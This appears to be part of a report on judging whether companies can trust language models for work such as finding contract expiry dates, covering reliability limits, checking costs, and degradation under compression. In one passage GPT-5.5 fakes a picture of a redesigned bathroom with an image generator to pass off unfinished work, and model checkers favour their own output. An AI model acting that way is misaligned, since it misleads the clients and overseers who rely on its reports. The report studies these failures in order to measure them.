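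### When the task itself limits reliability

Two lawyers will usually agree on a contract's expiry date, but two clients may disagree about an advertisement. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that this difference limits how reliable any model can be. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where X is the input and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the entropy of the target, which measures how uncertain someone would be about it without seeing the input. I(X; Y) is the amount of that uncertainty the input removes.

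For example, suppose contracts of a certain kind end on one of four equally common dates, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. If a contract runs for three years from delivery but the delivery date is in another document, the contract might only narrow the end date down to two possibilities. One bit of uncertainty then remains, and the ceiling is 0.5.

Majumdar's main result is that no model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size or design. A model computes its output from the input and some random choices that have nothing to do with the right answer. Processing can lose information about the answer but can't create it. He divides the gap below a perfect ceiling into two parts:

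1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

Here δᵣ comes from missing information that someone could supply, and δᵤ comes from matters of taste or judgement that have no fixed answer. This gives three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Only missing information | Factual questions, medical diagnosis |
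| Unverifiable | At least partly taste or judgement | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

The contract that runs from delivery belongs in the middle row. If the company also gives the model the delivery record, the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar proves that such extra context can raise the ceiling by at most δᵣ. So before the company blames the model for a wrong date, it should check whether a lawyer could have found the right date in the same documents.

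On a task with a ceiling of 0.9, even the best possible model can have a success rate of only 50%. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely answers and the input narrows them down to two. The input removes 9 of the 10 bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 0.9, but the model still has to guess between the two remaining answers.

The result also depends on what counts as the target. A client who wants an advertisement doesn't need the exact one a freelancer made, because any good one will do. Majumdar treats two programs as equivalent if they pass the same tests, but deciding whether two advertisements are equivalent is much harder. His theorem limits how well a model can match one particular answer, so it is less relevant where clients accept many. Agents could therefore succeed on nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index, even though Majumdar would probably call many of those projects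 unverifiable.

Majumdar also compares benchmarks where the top models score similarly. Their scores were close to perfect on mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. This fits his theory, but strict graders or a weakness that all the models share would produce the same pattern.

A second result is that if each token has at least a probability ε of making the output unacceptable, an output of L tokens is acceptable with a probability of at most e^(−εL). When ε is 0.001, this limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 5% for 3,000. The proof assumes that later tokens can't repair an earlier mistake, but real agents often do repair their mistakes, for example by running a program and fixing what breaks. Majumdar accounts for this by adding a checker that corrects the output along the way, and argues that such a checker suits code, where many mistakes show up close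 to where they occur. It may suit poetry less well, because whether a line works can depend on lines that haven't been written yet.

Even when a task's output can be fully verified, models may do the task badly or people may need a lot of work to check it. OpenAI's lowest success rate is for writing code, even though programmers can run and test it. The text of a supply agreement may fully determine its expiry date, but someone still has to read the agreement to check the model's answer. The effort a check takes and the share of mistakes it catches matter more to the company's decision than the kind of task.

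### When the checker makes mistakes

Few checks are perfect. If a checker catches a share s of the mistakes and never rejects a correct answer, checked use is worth

10p − 200(1 − p)(1 − s) − 3

These are the values per contract for different levels of reliability, with the same costs as before:

| Model's reliability | No check | Perfect check | Check that catches 80% | Check that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
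| 90% | −11.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| 95% | −0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 97% | 3.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

If the checker catches every mistake, the company can use any model that is right more than 30% of the time. If the checker misses one mistake in five, the model has to be right 86% of the time, and if the checker misses half, about 94%. Checking stops being worth its cost once the model is 98.5% reliable with a perfect checker, or 97% reliable with one who catches half the mistakes. A checker who catches less than about 32% of mistakes is never worth paying for at these prices. Each correct answer the checker rejects loses the company another 10.

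People often miss a model's mistakes, as the consultants did when they used GPT-4 on the misleading business case. A second model is a cheaper checker, but Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. Models from different companies also often fail on the same questions.

The Center for AI Safety measured how far an automated judge can go wrong. The judge was an agent that opened the files for each project and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted it until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

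| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the automated judge accepted every project that people accepted, people had rejected about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D model. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help people choose between models. But a company that used it to decide which work to accept would mostly accept bad work, and could not have predicted this from the judge's good results on earlier models.

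### How a finding expires

A test result describes one model with one prompt and one set of documents, so users can make it out of date by changing the prompt or the documents, even if they keep the same model. Suppose the model gets 2% of plain contracts and 20% of awkward ones wrong, and awkward ones make up 5% of the total. It is right 97.1% of the time, which makes even unchecked use worthwhile. If a new supplier raises the awkward share to 20%, the model is right only 94.4% of the time, and each unchecked contract loses money on average.

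Prompts change too. A colleague may add a request for short answers without thinking of it as a change to the system, but a similar request made one of Moon's models stop declining most questions. The people checking may also grow less careful after a month without a mistake, which lowers s even if p stays the same.

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. If the old version gets 20 of a company's 1,000 contracts wrong and the new one gets 10 different ones wrong, the company has fewer mistakes, but all 10 are new, possibly in the kinds of contract where staff have learned to trust the model.

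Damage from compression is harder to notice. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by pruning, which removes some of its parameters, or by quantization, which stores them with fewer digits. The model's average score may barely change while some of its abilities collapse. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (November 2026), Wang and Bagci examined which abilities fail first. They damaged eight models in four random ways, such as adding noise or deleting layers, and with three real compression methods. They tested each model on 16 tasks, with four ways of answering.

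The tasks failed in much the same order whatever the damage. Within a model, the order under one kind of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90 with the order under another, and the order under compression had one of 0.875 with the order under random damage. Three things predicted what would fail early:

- **A narrow margin.** Tasks failed sooner if the intact model gave the right answer only slightly more probability than the best wrong one. This predicted fragility better than the model's original accuracy did.
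- **A rare answer.** Models lost facts with uncommon answers before facts with common ones. When they got a capital city wrong, they usually named a more familiar city.
- **A demanding format.** Choosing from a list survived longest, followed by writing the answer, writing it as structured data (JSON) and writing it twice in a fixed template.

Wang and Bagci describe the decline as

ability left = exp(−n × h)

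where ability is accuracy above chance compared with the intact model, h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of a task in one format. Under compression, n was typically 1.4 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing one, 2.1 times for structured data and 6.5 times for writing the answer twice. If compression leaves 90% of a model's ability to choose the right answer, this predicts about 86% for writing it, 80% for structured data and 50% for the double answer. A company that tested a model with multiple-choice questions and then asks it for dates in a structured file could therefore lose more than the test suggests. Many of the failures in the double format were errors in the template, and most of those still contained the right answer, so more forgiving software could recover some of them.

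Wang and Bagci could predict the compressed model's accuracy on twelve tasks from its results on four other calibration tasks. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every ability declines equally. Fragility measured in other model families worked almost as well.

An error of 11 points is far too large to show whether a model is still 98.5% reliable. The predictions are better suited to choosing what to retest first, such as unusual ways of stating an end date. However, the order did not carry over from one model to another under GPTQ, the only quantization method in the study. It also did not hold well for long answers, such as code and multi-step reasoning, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place.

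### From trial to routine use

Since a result can expire, the company needs a way to notice when it has. One workable procedure is:

1. Before any testing, write down what counts as a correct answer, what a mistake costs and what a check costs. Work out the required reliability from these figures, so that a good first impression can't lower the standard.
2. Test the model on old contracts with known dates, using the same version, prompt and settings that staff will use. If the model does badly, the company can stop here at little cost.
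3. Run the model alongside the lawyers on new contracts for a few weeks. The lawyers should write down the dates before they see the model's answers, because a plausible date is easy to accept.
4. Measure the checkers as well, by slipping some wrong dates into their work. If they catch 16 out of 20, s is about 80%, though with so few cases it could easily be 60% or 90%.
5. Start real use with every answer checked. Drop the check only for kinds of contract that have enough results without a mistake.
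6. Keep checking a random sample of the contracts that no longer get a routine check, and go back to checking everything if the sample contains too many mistakes.
7. Retest after any change to the model, the prompt, the settings or the mix of documents.

The sample in the sixth step can be fairly small. Suppose the company processes 1,000 contracts a month, checks 50 at random, and raises an alarm if it finds two or more mistakes. If the true error rate is 1%, it will have a false alarm in about 9% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the company has a 72% chance of noticing in the first month and a 92% chance within two. Checking the sample costs 150 a month, compared with 3,000 for checking every contract. The sample has to be random and include answers the model was confident about. Corrections that staff happen to make can't replace it, because they include only the mistakes that someone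 noticed.

To test a new version of the model, the company should keep a fixed set of contracts that includes past failures, add some recent ones, and run both the old and new versions on all of them. It should compare the answers contract by contract as well as the totals. If the old version gets 6 out of 300 wrong and the new one gets 3 wrong, the difference could easily be chance. But if the old version got right all three contracts that the new one got wrong, and all three set the end date by a fiscal year, a lawyer should read contracts with that feature before the company switches.
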